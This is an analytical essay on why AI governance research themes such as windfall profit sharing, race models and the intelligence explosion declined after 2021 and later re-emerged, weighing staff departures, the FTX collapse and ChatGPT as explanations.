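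Peter Cihon led AI and cybersecurity policy at the software company GitHub, where he advocated for developers and open source. He is now a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, working on standards and industry partnerships (TechCongress' *Peter Cihon*). Carrick Flynn studied export controls on chips and chip-making equipment at CSET, which now lists him as former staff.

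Four of the six therefore worked for technology companies at some point, and two later advised governments. Leung and O'Keefe also helped write "Frontier AI Regulation", so some of the same people moved from one agenda to the other. But the order of events suggests that these moves were not the main cause. O'Keefe finished the Windfall Clause report while he was at OpenAI, and OpenAI helped pay for it. Garfinkel never left, and GovAI still changed under his direction. Departures explain the decline of GovAI's general work on world politics much better, because Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding had written so much of it.

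Company jobs may also discourage some kinds of research. In 2021 a reader worried about GovAI's independence, because Dafoe would help lead it while working for DeepMind, whose owner, Alphabet, could lose money from strict regulation. GovAI replied that it intended to have a board without an industry majority, and that people would step aside where they had a clear conflict of interest. A list of jobs cannot show whether anyone changed topics to avoid such a conflict, and six people are a very small sample.

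### The FTX collapse and the word "longtermism"

One explanation is that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 made talk of the far future and superintelligence embarrassing, so people chose safer subjects. The collapse exposed a fraud. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had associated himself with effective altruism, and his Future Fund had quickly become a large funder of work on AI risk and pandemics.

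Flynn's career connects this explanation directly to the older agenda. He ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. That April, OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) reported that a political committee affiliated with Bankman-Fried had spent more than $7 million to support him. No other congressional candidate in the country had received even half as much outside spending. Flynn lost the Democratic primary by 26,101 votes to 13,052, according to the EA Forum's page about him. So the association with Bankman-Fried was attracting suspicion half a year before the exchange failed, although this is evidence about Flynn's campaign more than about anyone's research.

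The Future Fund's collapse reduced funding less than it might have. Berger (2024), who runs Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that it had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. The collapse more than halved Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for global catastrophic risks. It concluded that its own money could now achieve more in that area, and early in 2023 it lifted a pause on new commitments. GovAI drew on $4.2 million of donations that year and spent $3.9 million. A shortage of money might have hurt smaller groups, but it did not force GovAI to give up its older themes.

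The evidence for a loss of reputation comes mainly from participants. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), William MacAskill recalled that leading effective altruists adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX collapsed, asking what was good for the movement's brand rather than what was true and important. He thought this was a mistake that had made public discussion wither. MacAskill knew the people involved, but he was also arguing for a change of direction, and he did not measure what they had stopped writing about.

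Some documentary evidence suggests that the vocabulary changed. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* says the team of that name was formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". The new name drops both of the movement's labels, though it may just describe the work better. Not everyone became more cautious. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, published a statement on the ethics of accepting money, and its *2022 Annual Report* (2022) also says it was inclined to do more public outreach.

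The scandal seems to have done much more damage to the word "longtermism" than to concern about advanced AI, since talk of catastrophe became more respectable in 2023, at least among governments. That year, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that future AI might threaten human survival, and the 28 countries at Bletchley Park discussed losing control of the technology.

Researchers of AI's present harms, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, objected that talk of superintelligence was a distraction, and this objection applied to frontier regulation too. Leicht noted that opponents called the proposed safety tests a way for leading companies to capture their regulators. Civil society groups also heavily criticized safety advocates, and Berger acknowledged complaints that Open Philanthropy had too much influence on the debate. These criticisms gave governance researchers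 little reason to prefer frontier regulation to profit sharing, which would at least have answered the complaint that AI enriches a few companies.

### Work that stayed private

Some researchers may have kept working but stopped publishing. MacAskill wrote in 2025 that effective altruists and people close to them were doing a great deal of analysis, but mostly in person, in private Slack channels or in Google documents. He said this was because people were busy and the public forums had become too dull to attract them.

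Another possible explanation is that researchers thought their conclusions too dangerous to share. The results of the Rethink Priorities survey first circulated only on request, which fits this explanation, but organisations restrict documents for many reasons. Muehlhauser had already mentioned unpublished work in 2021, so private work was not new. If danger were the main reason, race models would be among the most likely subjects to disappear, because they analyse how states compete for military advantage, but researchers published several in 2022 and 2023. This explanation is hard to rule out because private work leaves few traces, but there is little positive evidence for it.

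### Language models as something to regulate

Because of ChatGPT and its competitors, regulators could also write rules about specific products, the companies that made them and the computing power used to train them. Open Philanthropy shifted funding toward language models too. In 2023 it invited research proposals on testing agents built from these models and on forecasting the models' effects.

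Garfinkel criticised the older "brain in a box" scenarios before ChatGPT. His criticism became much easier to believe once several companies were selling similar models and improving them every few months.

This explanation accounts well for why domination by one actor, structural risk and the intelligence explosion lost ground, since tests of a single model largely miss them. It works less well for the economics of AI, which language models made more concrete. Most of the support for it comes from the content of the rules rather than from people saying that language models changed their minds.

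### The explanations compared by theme

GovAI left Oxford in 2021, and in November 2022 FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. These events are too close together for yearly counts of papers to separate their effects. Even the late fall in GovAI's work on the older themes fits more than one explanation, since a paper published in 2023 may have been started well before FTX collapsed or ChatGPT was released. On timing alone, the demand for proposals, the FTX scandal and the appeal of language models as something to regulate explain the decline about equally well.

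Comparing which themes lost ground is a better test, because each explanation implies a different pattern. If the cause was a scandal over longtermism, talk of superintelligence should have declined most and profit sharing least. If it was demand from governments, the ideas that governments could not adopt should have declined, and if it was people leaving, the subjects they worked on should have.

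| Theme | Explanation that fits best | What brought it back | Form by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic strategic questions | They had yielded little usable guidance | Expectations that AGI was close, and new donors | Macrostrategy research, notably at Forethought |
| Sharing extreme profits | Governments wanted rules of their own, and the clause asked companies for a promise | Enormous company valuations and public discontent | Wealth fund proposals, a Senate bill and Anthropic's pledge |
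| Ideal institutions | Governments wanted measures they could adopt soon | Expectations that AGI was close | Detailed designs by Bostrom and MacAskill |
| Domination by one actor | Tests of a single model cannot detect it | Calls for the US to win a race to superintelligence | Plans for deterrence and safeguards against coups |
| Race models | The new rules were for companies, and most models were about states | Amodei's call for a slower pace | Economic models of a slowdown |
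| Structural risk | Tests of a single model cannot detect it | The argument about gradual disempowerment | Research, and a category in official risk reports |
| Intelligence explosion | Rules covered what a released model could do to the public | Aschenbrenner's essays and evidence of faster AI research | Company thresholds and proposals to limit capability in steps |

The entries in the second column are judgements about which explanation fits best, and several themes could have more than one cause. Demand from governments and the appeal of language models account for most of the entries, but they are hard to tell apart because ChatGPT set off both. Neither the FTX collapse nor secrecy fits any theme better than the other explanations do. The table leaves out the rivalry between the United States and China because that topic gained attention over the whole period.

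### Why some ideas reached politics

Profit sharing and the pacing of progress became political questions in 2026, while race models and designs for ideal institutions returned mainly as research. One reason is that one person or organization could act on the political ideas without waiting for others. Anthropic's board could pledge shares without a new law, Sanders could propose a bill, and OpenAI could pause its own training for a time, though a lasting limit would need its rivals to take part. Forethought's international project, by contrast, would need several governments to agree, including the American one.

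Having figures people could argue about also helped the political ideas. Voters can understand a 5 percent stake or a half share, and journalists can report that a company's progress has doubled in speed. The Windfall Clause had figures in 2020, but no AI company was close to reaching them. Race models depend on the enmity between rivals, which nobody has measured.

Above all, AI companies raised both subjects themselves, and even Sanders quoted their proposals in support of his own. The companies' sponsorship gave the ideas more publicity than any research group could have. It also influenced the result, because the companies' versions let them decide how much to give and, so far, what to measure. No powerful organisation has a similar interest in promoting a world institution that would restrain both AI companies and the American government.

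Earlier research may have influenced what the companies offered. OpenAI employed O'Keefe for more than four years, so its staff could have known the argument for the Windfall Clause well. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI published a scheme for frontier developers to coordinate pauses based on safety tests, three years before the companies discussed limits of their own. But companies facing public anger about wealth and jobs might have made similar offers without that research.

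Being practical was not enough to win a proposal political attention. Companies could immediately adopt some of the safeguards against AI-assisted coups, yet these safeguards seem to have had much less political attention than share pledges. The safeguards offer voters no money, and they would limit the politicians whose support they need.

The themes that returned as research also have few people to work on them. MacAskill thought there were almost no new researchers available for many of them, while some employers offered technical AI safety researchers starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares. This may be changing, as Open Philanthropy renamed its "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" programme "Navigating Transformative AI", partly because it wanted to work on opportunities and other dangers as well as loss of control, according to *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's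 AI program*.

MacAskill compared the neglected subjects to AI takeover research as it stood in about 2014. The first government summit on AI safety came about nine years later. If Forethought's founders are right about how soon AI will do most AI research, people working on institutional design may have less time than that to find an audience.
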